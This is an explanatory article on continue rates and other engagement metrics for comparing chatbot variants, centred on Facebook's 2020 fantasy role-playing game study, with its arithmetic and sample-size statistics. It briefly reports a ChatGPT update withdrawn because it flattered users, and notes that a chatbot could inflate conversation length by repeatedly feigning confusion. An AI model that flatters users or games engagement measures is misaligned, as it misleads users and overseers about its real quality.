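# Continue Rates as a Live Measure of Chatbot Quality, and What Distorts Them

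## What does it mean to judge a chatbot by whether people keep using it?

The company behind a chatbot usually has several candidate versions of the model to choose from. One way to choose is to run these versions (the variants) at the same time, assign real users to them at random, and count how many people keep chatting afterwards. The continue rate is the share of finished conversations after which the user starts another. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) defined it for a fantasy role-playing game in which people talk with characters that a model plays.

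Continue rates are one measure of what product teams call engagement, which is how much people use a product, regardless of what they get from it. A high rate is therefore evidence of quality only if there is reason to think that use reflects quality, and that depends a good deal on what the chatbot is for.

### Test sets, ratings and choices

Language models are usually scored offline, on a fixed test set of questions with known answers or prompts with reference replies. That works for arithmetic, but casual conversation has no answer key. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who asks what the chatbot thinks of Barack Obama, a question with hundreds of reasonable replies. A score that counts words shared with a reference reply gives low marks to good answers missing from the references, as *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions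 of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chat app Chai, argued. Test sets also go out of date, because people talk about the news. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) points out that a static benchmark cannot measure how well a chatbot keeps up with changing topics.

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) describes an "eval-engagement gap" at firms that run chatbots, in which an update passes thorough offline tests but produces no gain among live users. The gap alone does not establish which measurement to believe, because an update might fix real errors that few users notice.

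Paid raters can judge open-ended replies. But Shuster and colleagues object that crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) take part for the money rather than the conversation, so they may not talk about the same things as real users.

Ratings from real users are stated preferences, meaning what people say they like when asked, but most people don't answer. *Athena 2.0* (2021), which describes a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa speakers, reports ratings from only about 20% of users, and there is no particular reason to think they resemble the rest. Asking more often interrupts the conversation that the ratings are supposed to measure, as Roller and colleagues note.

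A revealed preference is one that people show by making a choice that requires giving something up, and continuing to talk to a chatbot takes time. The server automatically logs this choice for every user, so no survey is needed, but the log doesn't record the reason. Irvine and colleagues explicitly assume that people who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. Roller and colleagues think the length and frequency of conversations reflect the ability to create a "sticky habit" more than the quality of the interaction.

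Much of this disagreement depends on the type of chatbot. If the product is a game or a companion, making users want more of it is close to the goal. With a tool, a good answer may end the conversation, so a long session with a travel-booking bot is probably a bad sign. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) sorts systems by how many turns a session should take: a single step for some, several turns for customer service or travel planning, and ten or more for a social chatbot.

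### The signals, from minutes to months

The common measures differ mainly in how long a team has to wait for them.

| Signal | Formula | Shortest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the last message | chatbot messages that the user answers within a time limit ÷ all chatbot messages | minutes |
| Continue rate | finished episodes after which the user starts another ÷ all finished episodes | one episode |
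| Mean conversation length | user messages ÷ sessions | one session |
| Day-X retention | new users active on day X after their first conversation ÷ all new users in the group | X days |

The time limit for counting a reply is a convention. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's report on the models behind its AI characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) count a user as continuing if the user carries on within 10 minutes of the model's response. Irvine and colleagues set no limit in their simplest scheme, where a chatbot message counts as engaging if the user replies at all.

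A continue rate needs conversations with a definite end. In the role-playing game, each conversation, called an episode, runs for a set number of turns, and then the player decides whether to go on. The continue rate of a variant is the fraction of its episodes after which the player went on.

Most chat apps don't mark where a conversation ends, so the analyst has to choose a rule. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a study of a nutrition chatbot, defines a conversation as a run of messages no more than five minutes apart. A shorter cutoff can split one long conversation into two short ones, even though users did nothing differently. Mean conversation length therefore depends on the rule too. Irvine and colleagues define it as MCL(D) = (1/|D|) Σ |C|, where D is the set of sessions and |C| is the number of user messages in session C.

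Commercial operators usually want to raise retention in the end, often measured at day 30. Measuring it takes a lot of time and resources, because the users in the test have to stay with the same chatbot for the whole period. Chai's researchers therefore first compared variants by mean conversation length over twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. Only a variant that beat the previous best went on to a thirty-day retention test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

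Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Multi-Modal Interactions on User Engagement*, settled for next-day retention because of the same expense. However, retention figures with the same name may not be comparable. Their formula averages over conversations and Chai's averages over users, so a person with twenty conversations counts twenty times in their figure but once in Chai's.

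Meta reports two further measures. Engagement breadth takes, for each user, the share of periods in the test window with any activity, and averages that share over all users. Engagement depth is the total amount of activity divided by the number of users who were active at all:

breadth = (1/n) Σ (active periods of user i ÷ periods in the window)

depth = Σ (activity of user i) ÷ (number of users with any activity)

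A variant that persuades many hesitant people to try a short chat can lower depth without serving anyone worse, because it adds light users to the denominator.

### What five percentage points are worth

Suppose that after every episode, every user goes on with the same probability c. Everyone has a first episode, a share c has a second, a share c² has a third, and so on. The expected number of episodes per user is

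1 + c + c² + c³ + … = 1/(1 − c).

At a continue rate of c = 70%, the expected number of episodes is 1/0.30, or 3.3. At 75% it is 1/0.25, or 4.0, which is a fifth more. The same five-point increase has a larger effect at higher rates. Going from 90% to 95% halves the share who leave, which doubles the expected number of episodes from 10 to 20.

Real users don't all have the same c. If half continue with probability 90% and half with probability 50%, the two groups average 10 and 2 episodes, so the overall mean is 6. Putting the average probability, 70%, into the formula predicts only 3.3. Pooling the episodes gives the correct mean. Out of every 12 episodes, 10 lead to another, so the pooled continue rate is 10/12, or about 83%, and 1/(1 − 10/12) is 6. The pooled rate always gives the correct mean because each user leaves exactly once. But the users with the higher probability supplied 10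 of the 12 episodes, so the pooled rate mostly describes them.

How likely people are to keep using a chatbot also changes as they get used to it. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, the number of messages, conversations and days of use all declined over seven weeks, in every group and with every version of the chatbot.

In the role-playing game, users meet a new random variant in each episode, which makes total use harder to predict. A user who has one episode with a 75% variant and only 70% variants after that can expect 1 + 0.75 × 3.33 = 3.5 episodes. The user can expect 4.0 only by keeping the 75% variant throughout. Continue rates from this kind of test are enough to rank the variants, but forecasting total use from them requires an extra assumption.

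### Why chance has to do the assigning

An A/B test randomly assigns users or conversations to different versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Random assignment helps deal with confounds, which are factors other than the model's replies that differ between the groups and affect the measure. For example, enthusiasts, late-night users and people who opened the app by mistake may continue at different rates. Random assignment gives each version roughly the same mix of these users, and the remaining differences in the mix shrink as the groups grow.

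Zhang and colleagues compared text-only conversations with conversations that also included images or audio, on a platform with 146,179 users. Text-only conversations averaged 15.77 turns, with next-day retention of 0.105; the others averaged 28.97 turns, with retention of 0.139. They attribute the difference to the images and audio. But users could ask for images or voice calls, and the platform sent images partly according to how deep the conversation had gone. So keen users were more likely to end up in the multimedia group, and a long conversation was more likely to contain a picture because it was long. The pictures may well have caused some of the difference, but these data don't show how much.

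Variants also need to run at the same time. If the nutrition study had used one chatbot in its early weeks and another in its late weeks, the later one would have looked worse even if the two were identical, because use was falling anyway. Chai's researchers report gains only relative to a baseline that ran at the same time, because their user population, interface and platform size kept changing. Concurrent random assignment, in which all variants are live and one is picked at random, exposes every variant to the same changes.

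### Alexa and XiaoIce

Two projects of the 2010s used conversation length as a goal well before anyone measured continue rates in the role-playing game. In September 2016, Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million contest in which university teams built "socialbots" meant to hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. A user who said "Alexa, let's chat" got one of the competing bots at random, without learning which. This was concurrent random assignment, with equal traffic to all the bots during the semifinals, though much of the official judging was based on ratings.

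*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that Amazon asked users to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt "about speaking with this socialbot again". The ratings were therefore stated preferences about the same choice that a continue rate records.

The bots fell far short of 20 minutes. Ram and colleagues report that conversations with the three finalists had a median length of 1 minute 53 seconds and 11 turns, and that nine in ten ended within about 8 minutes. *Athena 2.0* mentions many conversations of only one or two turns with people who had not meant to start one. Random assignment spreads these accidental conversations evenly, so they lower every bot's average without favouring any.

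*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) found that users' star ratings were noisy, with some clearly bad conversations scoring well, and found no correlation between the ratings and the praise or complaints users voiced while talking. Conversation length correlated moderately with the number of turns containing praise, and the researchers adopted length as an alternative measure of quality. The correlation supports that choice less than it seems to, because a longer conversation has more turns that could contain praise, and the correlation between length and complaints was only slightly weaker.

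Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a social chatbot, in China in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measured its success by conversation-turns per session and reported an average of 23. By the arithmetic above, that corresponds to a 96% chance of a further turn after each one. They acknowledged that a bot could inflate this number for a while by repeatedly asking "I don't understand, what do you mean?", and that a skill that completes a task quickly would lower it. To counter this, they averaged over one to six months, reasoning that people stop returning to a bland bot and learn to trust a useful one.

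Zhou and colleagues also cite an average of 14.6 turns for the Alexa systems of 2018, which they describe as close to the figure for XiaoIce's third generation. The users, languages and devices differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model was better.

### Who runs live tests now

Meta puts every model update for its AI characters through a week-long randomised test on users of its apps. Such testing is almost necessary for social chat because, as Nie and colleagues observe, these systems lack the objective benchmarks available for assistants that answer questions or write code.

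OpenAI tests ChatGPT updates on live users as well as on offline benchmarks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls the offline evaluations "a proxy" for usefulness and explains that promising updates go to a small number of users in an A/B test. The company then looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which combine stated and revealed preference. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks but says the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. That time scale is sensible for an assistant, because someone who gets a quick answer and leaves can still count as a success if they come back the next day.

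According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates became ChatGPT's key success metrics. The investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cites four employees who described a test of candidate updates. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released that update in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people.

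Smaller operators use the same methods. Slingshot AI runs a mental-health chatbot, Ash, and *SAGE* (2026) describes how it compares up to three candidate sets of instructions at a time against the current one, with day-1 retention as the main measure. Slingshot drops candidates that do worse on offline checks for safety or flattery. The paper prefers retention to clinical questionnaires because the system logs it automatically, while surveys burden users and many stop answering them. It also cites evidence that heavier users of Ash show more improvement in depression symptoms. This offers some reassurance, but people who are getting better may also find it easier to keep up a routine, so the association doesn't establish that choosing instructions for higher retention helps more people get better.

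Live tests in commerce tend to measure actions closer to a sale than continued use. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a test of AI presenters on Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping service. The test included almost two million visitors, and the new system raised product-page views per visitor by 0.91%. The two groups saw entirely different systems, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the language model.

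The software-monitoring company Datadog now sells a tool that lets engineering teams compare versions of an AI agent on live traffic as well as on prepared test sets, as InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reported in November. Long-running comparisons are harder to maintain. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* notes that business platforms often can't keep a control group on an old model, because doing so costs money and gives customers inconsistent versions of the product. Once everyone has the new model, these teams have to use observational methods, which are again subject to confounding.

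## How did the first comparison by continue rate work, and what did it find?

The continue rate began as a side benefit of collecting training data. In 2020, Shuster and colleagues at Facebook AI Research wanted chatbots to learn from people who talk to them for fun. They released a free game for the public to play with their models, retrained the models on what players wrote, and put the new models back into the game. The server already recorded whether each player started another conversation, so the researchers could also see which models people preferred to keep playing with.

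### A game with a fixed ending

The setting came from LIGHT ("Learning in Interactive Games with Humans and Text"), an earlier research project in which crowdworkers helped create a medieval fantasy world described entirely in words. The *LIGHT* page on the site of ParlAI, Facebook's software for dialogue research, lists 663 locations and 1,755 types of character. Crowdworkers, 1,052 in all, had also acted out 8,538 conversations in this world, and every model in the comparison learned from those.

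The new version ran in Facebook Messenger. *Dialogue in the Wild* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the study, reports that the team bought Facebook ads aimed at people interested in online gaming and role-playing, and at people similar to those who had already engaged with the game. The continue rates therefore come from people who like this kind of game, a narrower group than chatbot users in general.

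At the start of an episode, the game gives the player a character with a short backstory and a location. A model plays a second character in the same place. The two take turns until each has sent six messages.

An automated "dungeon master" also awards stars for good acting. It ranks the player's message against a large set of other possible replies by how well each fits the conversation. A message in the top 2,000 earns two stars, one in the top 1,000 earns three, and one in the top 100 earns four. Players earn badges and a leaderboard position by collecting stars. These rewards probably make players more likely to keep playing, whichever model they have just talked to.

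After the twelfth message, the player has four options:

- keep the same character and move to a new location, where someone new is waiting
- stay in the same place until a new character arrives
- start again with a completely new pair of characters and a new setting
- end the game

The first three all count as continuing. (The team added this choice of ways to continue after launch, and that change alone raised the rate.)

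### From choices to a rate

The server kept a pool of models and picked one at random for each episode, so a player who continued would often meet a different model next time. The decision to continue therefore showed whether the player still wanted to play after six exchanges with a model, not whether they wanted more of that same model.

The researchers averaged each variant's continue rate over all players and episodes. They compared rates only within the same batch of data collection, because changes to the game could also affect the rates.

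About 4% of the episodes in the training data have total scores so low that the player must have stopped before the sixth message. The study doesn't say whether such an episode counts as a decision to stop or is left out of the calculation. If 72 of every 100 episodes lead to another and 4 of the other 28 ended early, the continue rate is 72% with the unfinished episodes included and 75% without them. The choice would distort the ranking only if players left some variants early more often than others, but it is a reason not to compare these rates with figures from another product.

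### What differed between the models

All the models in the game were retrieval models, which pick each reply from a fixed list of messages that people have written. The team chose this type for safety, because they could check the whole list for offensive language in advance. They also trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) that writes its own replies, but they tested it only offline.

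A retrieval model gives each candidate reply y a score s(x, y) for how well it fits the conversation so far, x. It then sends the reply with the highest score. In training, the model sees the reply that a person really gave along with some wrong replies y′, and the training procedure adjusts it to reduce

loss = −log [ exp s(x, y) ÷ (exp s(x, y) + Σ exp s(x, y′)) ].

The loss is small when the real reply scores far above the wrong ones. Normally, the wrong replies come from other conversations.

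The variants differed in four ways.

The smaller models had 90 million parameters and the larger ones 622 million. Both were pretrained on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit discussion.

Some variants learned only from the crowdworkers' conversations. Others also learned from 50,982 messages that players had written during the first round of the game.

The team had noticed that the models repeated themselves, so they used negative context training, which adds messages from earlier in the same conversation to the wrong replies y′. A model then has a higher loss if it gives a high score to something already said.

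A bland reply like "that sounds nice" fits almost any conversation, so a retrieval model is liable to choose it too often. Decoding control adjusts the scores of candidate replies when the model is choosing one, according to how specific each reply is, as measured by how rare its words are. This needs no extra training.

These models are now outdated. The model behind Meta's AI characters, as Nie and colleagues describe it, writes its own replies and has 70 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the larger model in the game. The results below illustrate the method, but they are a poor guide to which design choices would help a chatbot today.

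### The nine continue rates

Four factors with two settings each make sixteen combinations. Shuster and colleagues report continue rates for nine of them, all from the second round of the game.

| Training data | Negative context | Decoding control | 90 million parameters | 622 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers only | no | no | not reported | 68.2 ± 1.4% |
| Crowdworkers only | yes | no | 72.2 ± 1.9% | 69.9 ± 1.9% |
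| Crowdworkers only | yes | yes | 74.1 ± 2.0% | 69.9 ± 2.0% |
| Crowdworkers and game | yes | no | 73.6 ± 1.8% | 70.6 ± 2.1% |
| Crowdworkers and game | yes | yes | 75.2 ± 2.0% | 71.8 ± 1.9% |

Neither version of the study defines the ± figures. Many gaps between neighbouring variants are smaller than these figures, so the exact order of the nine is less certain than the overall pattern.

The small model with game data, negative context training and decoding control had the highest continue rate, at 75.2%. The large model with none of these had the lowest, at 68.2%. If every episode had used the same variant and all players had been alike, players would have averaged 1/(1 − c) episodes, where c is the continue rate. That works out to 4.0 episodes per player for the best variant and 3.1 for the worst.

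The size of the data set allows a rough check on the overall continue rate. The game had 13,188 players, and the training data contain 41,131 episodes, or about 3.1 per player. If each player leaves once, the pooled continue rate is 1 − 13,188/41,131, or 68%. That is at the bottom of the range in the table, which is plausible because the data also cover the first round, when no model had learned from the game yet.

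The larger model had a lower continue rate than the smaller one in all four comparisons where the other settings matched. The researchers hadn't expected this, since the larger model did better on automatic tests. Crowdworkers who tried both found that the larger one made fewer mistakes but was more often boring or repetitive. A team relying on the automatic tests would have picked the larger model and lost players.

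Game data also helped in all four matched comparisons. Shuster and colleagues treat this as their most important result, because it means the cycle of playing and retraining produced models that people wanted to play with for longer. But the result covers only one pass through the cycle, since the variants with game data had learned only from the first round. The study reports no continue rates for the models that also learned from the second round, so the evidence that those models were better comes entirely from offline tests.

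### Checking the arithmetic

The study also gives one figure for each factor's effect, which the researchers describe as the change in continue rate from adjusting that factor while averaging over the others. Readers can check these figures by comparing pairs of variants that differ in only one factor. For example, the small model without decoding control had a continue rate of 72.2% without game data and 73.6% with it, a gain of 1.4 points.

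| Change | Reported effect (points) | Differences between matched pairs | Average of the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding game data | +1.3 ± 0.7 | +1.4, +1.1, +0.7, +1.9 | +1.3 |
| 90 million to 622 million parameters | −3.2 ± 0.7 | −2.3, −4.2, −3.0, −3.4 | −3.2 |
| Adding negative context training | +2.6 ± 1.3 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Adding decoding control | +2.5 ± 1.1 | +1.9, +1.6, 0.0, +1.2 | +1.2 |

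The matched pairs reproduce the reported effects of game data and model size, but not those of decoding control and negative context training. The effect of decoding control is less than half of what was reported, and the effect of negative context training is about two thirds.

Rounding can't explain this, because it could shift a difference by only 0.1. Giving more weight to variants with more episodes can't explain it either. The largest of the four differences for decoding control is 1.9 points, so no weighted average of them can reach 2.5. Negative context training has only one pair, so there is nothing to weight.

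The researchers may instead have compared the average of all the variants with a feature to the average of all those without it, whether or not they matched. With the nine rates in the table, that gives +1.9 for decoding control and +4.0 for negative context training, which don't match the reported figures either. It would also change the two effects that currently agree, to +1.9 for game data and −3.7 for size.

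The most likely explanation is that the averages include variants missing from the table. According to the 2020 text, negative context training helped models of both sizes, yet the table has no small model without it, so the team presumably had more results than they printed. They also tried versions of the model that summarise the conversation in 5 or 20 vectors, which the table doesn't distinguish. Nobody can check this guess without the missing rates.

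The published version, *Dialogue in the Wild*, doesn't settle the matter. It moves the full list of nine rates to an appendix, keeps only the four small models in the main text, and repeats all four effects unchanged. Shuster and colleagues didn't correct the preprint either; they last revised it the day after they submitted it.

The direction of each effect is the same in the reported figures and the table, but the relative sizes differ. In the reported figures, negative context training and decoding control each had about twice the effect of the game data. In the table, decoding control and the game data had about the same effect, and the only evidence for negative context training is one comparison between two large models. The averages from the matched pairs are safer to quote because anyone can recalculate them.

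### How the game paid for its own data

The researchers made each message a player had written into a training example, teaching the model to choose that message given everything before it in the conversation. Copying players this way relies on them writing good replies even when the model has just sent them something silly.

The researchers tested this by training on the models' messages instead of the players'. They measured how often a model could pick out the real reply from a list of 20, using conversations from the game. Models trained on the players' messages were right 86% of the time, compared with 74% for those trained on the models' messages. Discarding episodes with poor acting scores made the results slightly worse, so even the weakest players' messages were apparently useful for training.

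In the first of three rounds, the models had learned only from crowdworkers. The second round added the 50,982 player messages from the first, and the third added another 180,010 from the second. Accuracy on the game's test conversations rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then 87.6%. On the crowdworkers' test conversations, it rose only from 87.1% to 87.7%.

That contrast makes sense because the two groups talked so differently. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers did and "smiles" 12.9 times as often, while crowdworkers talked more about farms and the harvest. A model trained only on crowdworkers' conversations is badly prepared for someone who wants to go on a quest, which may be why the game data raised the continue rate.

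The cycle should speed up if better models keep players for longer, because each player then produces more data for the next model to learn from. The team paid for advertising to attract players but didn't pay the players themselves, so longer play also lowers the cost of each message. Shuster and colleagues point out that testing a bad model is expensive, because it drives away players the team has paid to attract.

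The study doesn't measure how strong this effect is, but its continue rates allow an estimate. Across the matched pairs, game data raised the average rate from 71.5% to 72.8%. By the formula 1/(1 − c), that is about 5% more episodes per player for the same advertising budget. Using only small models would have done more. They averaged 73.8%, against 70.6% for large models with the same settings, or about 12% more episodes. So one pass through the cycle gave a fairly modest boost to data collection, and most of the savings must have come from advertising a free game instead of paying crowdworkers.

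The researchers put the game's cost per message at one fifth of the crowdsourcing price. A footnote in the published version shows that this counts all 462,000 messages in the game data, half of which came from the models, whereas people wrote every message in the crowdsourced conversations. If only human messages are counted, the game cost about two fifths as much per message as crowdsourcing. This is the fairer comparison, because the models learned only from the players' messages. Both figures cover only advertising, not the cost of building and running the game.

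The study also estimates that reaching the same accuracy with crowdsourced data would cost over eight times as much. This exceeds the price ratio because each message from the game also taught the model more. With equal amounts of data, accuracy was 83.6% after training on game data and 80.6% after training on crowdsourced data. But the test conversations came from the game, which favours the game data.

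### What later work took up

Later projects adopted the cycle of deployment and retraining more readily than the continue rate. One reason may be that most chatbots have no set point, such as the twelfth message, at which the user must decide whether to go on.

Several members of the team later built BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta put on a public website. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, credit the game with large improvements but say that copying the human side works only if both sides play similar roles, as two characters in a fantasy world do. Someone giving instructions to an assistant doesn't want it to learn to give instructions back.

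The researchers judged the deployed chatbot by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users liked 4.0% of the messages from the full-size model and 3.4% of those from a version with 3 billion parameters. However, the two sets of ratings were collected at different times, and the researchers warn that the sets may not be comparable. The variants in the role-playing game had run at the same time, which avoided this problem.

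Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, continued the cycle with over 353,000 BlenderBot conversations. The assumption about good human replies did not hold here. Around 30% of participants were hostile or tried to trick the chatbot, and crowdworkers rated only 66% of human messages as good, compared with 83% of the chatbot's. Copying the users would probably have made the chatbot worse, so the team trained a reward model, which scores replies, and used it to teach the chatbot which replies to prefer. Crowdworkers then rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%.

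Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the same BlenderBot data but returned to measuring whether users kept talking. They applied this measure to individual replies, labelling a reply as good if the user answered it, and trained a model on these labels to choose between candidate replies. They were therefore using continuation to improve models rather than only to compare finished ones, as Irvine and colleagues were also doing at Chai.

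*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared several chatbots at Chai by retention and time spent in a 30-day live test. Each of three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters held users' attention less well than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the paper lists at over 175 billion. So people don't seem to enjoy smaller models more in general, even though the small model won in the role-playing game. But a chatbot that switched at random between the three small models beat GPT-3.5 on both measures.

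Among large products, the system behind Meta's AI characters most closely follows the 2020 study. Nie and colleagues' paper on the system cites that study as an early demonstration that a chatbot can keep improving through deployment, and Jason Weston is an author of both papers. Meta developed 15 versions of its model, using conversations with each one to help train the next. After the public launch, it tested eight new models live, usually giving the new model and the current one about 10% of traffic each, and seven of the eight increased use. Meta now trains the model mainly on comparisons of replies by paid annotators, and uses predictions of whether the user will continue only to help select training examples.

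## How many conversations does it take to tell two models apart?

The number depends mostly on how far apart the models' continue rates are. At a continue rate of about 72%, reliably detecting a difference of 3.3 percentage points takes roughly 2,900 episodes per variant, and a difference of 1.3 points takes 18,700. These figures assume that every episode is an independent observation, that the team compares only two variants, and that it looks at the result only once. Live tests often break all three assumptions.

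### The error in one rate

An episode counts as 1 if the player goes on and 0 if not. If the true continue rate is c, a single outcome has variance c(1 − c). Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √[c(1 − c) ÷ n]

The measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors (SE) of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the measured rate ± 1.96 SE is a 95% confidence interval.

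One of the small models in the role-playing game had a continue rate of 72.2 ± 1.9%. If 1.9 points is one standard error, then n = 0.722 × 0.278 ÷ 0.019², or about 560 episodes. If it is half the width of a 95% interval, the standard error is 0.97 points and n is about 2,100. Shuster and colleagues don't report the number of episodes, which would show whether 1.9 is the standard error or the half-width. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), which reports live tests of a coding assistant, does state that its ± figures are half-widths of 95% intervals.

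### What the nine rates can establish

The variance of a difference between two independent rates is the sum of their variances, so

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The ± figures combine in the same way. With decoding control added, the model above had a continue rate of 74.1 ± 2.0%, which is 1.9 ± 2.8 points higher than without it. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to +4.7 points. If they are standard errors, that interval is about twice as wide.

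The same is true of every neighbouring pair when the nine variants are ranked by continue rate. The largest gap between neighbours is 1.7 points, with a combined ± of about 2.4. The best and worst variants are 7.0 ± 2.4 points apart, a clear difference under either reading. Neighbours may still differ in quality because, as the Copilot paper points out, a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish that two models are equivalent.

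The four matched pairs for game data cover eight of the nine variants. Averaging the differences across these pairs halves the uncertainty, from about ±2.8 to ±1.4 points, because it uses four times as many episodes as a single pair. The same eight variants also form the matched pairs for model size, so each episode counts towards both comparisons. However, the average could hide cases where a feature helps one model and harms another.

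Shuster and colleagues give a smaller ± for these two averages, 0.7 points. A 95% interval that narrow would need about 63,000 episodes, but the whole game produced fewer than 43,000. The 0.7 is therefore almost certainly one standard error, which would need about 16,000. The eight variants contain about that many episodes if their own ± figures are 95% intervals, but only about 4,200 if they are standard errors. The variants' figures are therefore more likely to be 95% intervals, although they could be standard errors if unpublished variants supplied the missing episodes.

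On that reading, the 95% interval for the effect of game data runs from −0.1 to +2.7 points, so the study's most important result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The larger model's 3.2-point disadvantage is clear under either reading.

### Choosing the sample size in advance

A team planning a test needs to choose two error rates. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, usually 80%. For a two-sided test with equal groups, the number of episodes per variant is

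n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² c(1 − c) ÷ d²,

where d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Because d is squared, detecting half the difference takes four times as many episodes.

| Difference at a base rate of 72% | Episodes per variant | Comparable difference in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 127,000 | adding decoding control to the small model instead of game data |
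| 1.3 points | 18,700 | adding game data |
| 3.3 points | 2,900 | giving players a choice of ways to continue |
| 7.0 points | 650 | best variant against worst |

With 2,100 episodes per variant, a test has 80% power only for differences of 3.9 points or more. With 560 episodes, the difference must be at least 7.5 points, which is more than the whole spread of the nine variants.

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment* (2025) gives a formula without the factor of 2 and with a one-sided threshold. The formula suits a comparison with a known, fixed rate, but a live control group has sampling error too. For the 1.3-point difference, the formula gives a sample size of 7,400 episodes. With that many episodes per variant, a two-sided comparison of two live variants would detect the difference only about 42% of the time.

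Large effects take far fewer conversations to detect. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a live test of a customer-support agent in which the share of conversations handled without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. By the formula, 120 conversations per group would have been enough to detect that increase, and the test had about 17,600.

Measures that depend on ratings have less data. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes live tests of software agents that ran for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 ratings per condition. Adding a model's predictions of the missing ratings made more of the differences statistically significant. A continue rate doesn't need such predictions, because the server logs an outcome for every finished episode.

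Adjusting for what users did before the test also reduces noise. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) found that this cut the variance by 15.5% on a large consumer platform, while a language model's prediction of each user's behaviour cut it by only 1.3%. A 15.5% cut would lower the number of episodes needed from 18,700 to about 15,800. The adjustment wouldn't help with new users, who have no history.

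### Several episodes from one player

Players in the game averaged about three episodes each. An enthusiast tends to continue after every episode, whichever model is playing, so ten episodes from one enthusiast contain less information about the model than ten from different people.

How much this matters depends on how much players differ. Suppose each player always meets the same variant and the team follows all K players until they leave. The pooled continue rate is then 1 − 1/m, where m is the mean number of episodes per player. If V is the variance of that number across players, the variance of the continue rate is approximately V ÷ (K m⁴). Dividing this by the variance from the simple formula gives

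V ÷ [m(m − 1)].

If all users have the same probability of continuing, this ratio is exactly 1 and the simple formula is correct. For the earlier mix of users, half continuing with probability 90% and half with 50%, m = 6 and V = 62, so the ratio is 62/30, or about 2.1, and the test needs about twice as many episodes as the simple formula gives.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, describe a general remedy that Microsoft uses in its experiments. For a continue rate, it amounts to the following steps:

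- For each player, multiply the number of episodes by the overall continue rate and subtract the result from the number of times the player went on.
- Square these differences and add them up over all players.
- Take the square root and divide by the total number of episodes.

The result is a standard error clustered by player. Another method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of players, keeps all of each player's episodes, and measures how much the rate varies between samples. The customer-support test used this method, resampling customers rather than conversations.

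Treating prompts from the same user as independent can change a conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Meta's assistant by how often users gave a reply a heart emoji. They assigned users at random but treated a million prompts per group as independent. One version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline (p = 0.034), but that result would lose significance if clustering by user raised the variance by about 17%. Deng and colleagues show that when every user sends the same number of prompts, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per user and ρ is the correlation between outcomes from the same user. With five prompts per user, a correlation of about 0.04 would be enough. A more strongly optimised version received 28% more hearts, and that result would remain significant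 even if the variance increased eightfold.

In the role-playing game, the same player could meet several variants. This makes the comparison less noisy, because an enthusiast raises the rates of all the variants they meet. *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (Bakshy and Eckles, 2013) derives the effect for items, such as adverts, that appear in both groups of an experiment, and the same algebra applies to players. A player with *a* episodes on variant A and *b* on variant B adds noise in proportion to (*a* − *b*)². Six episodes on A alone contribute 36 units, whereas three on each variant contribute none. If each of the six episodes is assigned independently at random, the average contribution is 6 units, the same as from six different players.

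So the simple formula is roughly right for differences between variants in the game, even though players differ. This holds only if a player's enthusiasm raises every variant's rate by the same amount and one episode doesn't affect the decision after the next. Clustering by player is still safer because it doesn't rely on enthusiasm cancelling out. The clustered calculation has to keep each player's episodes from both variants together, because treating the variants as if they had separate players would lose the benefit of having the same players in both.

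### Picking a winner from many

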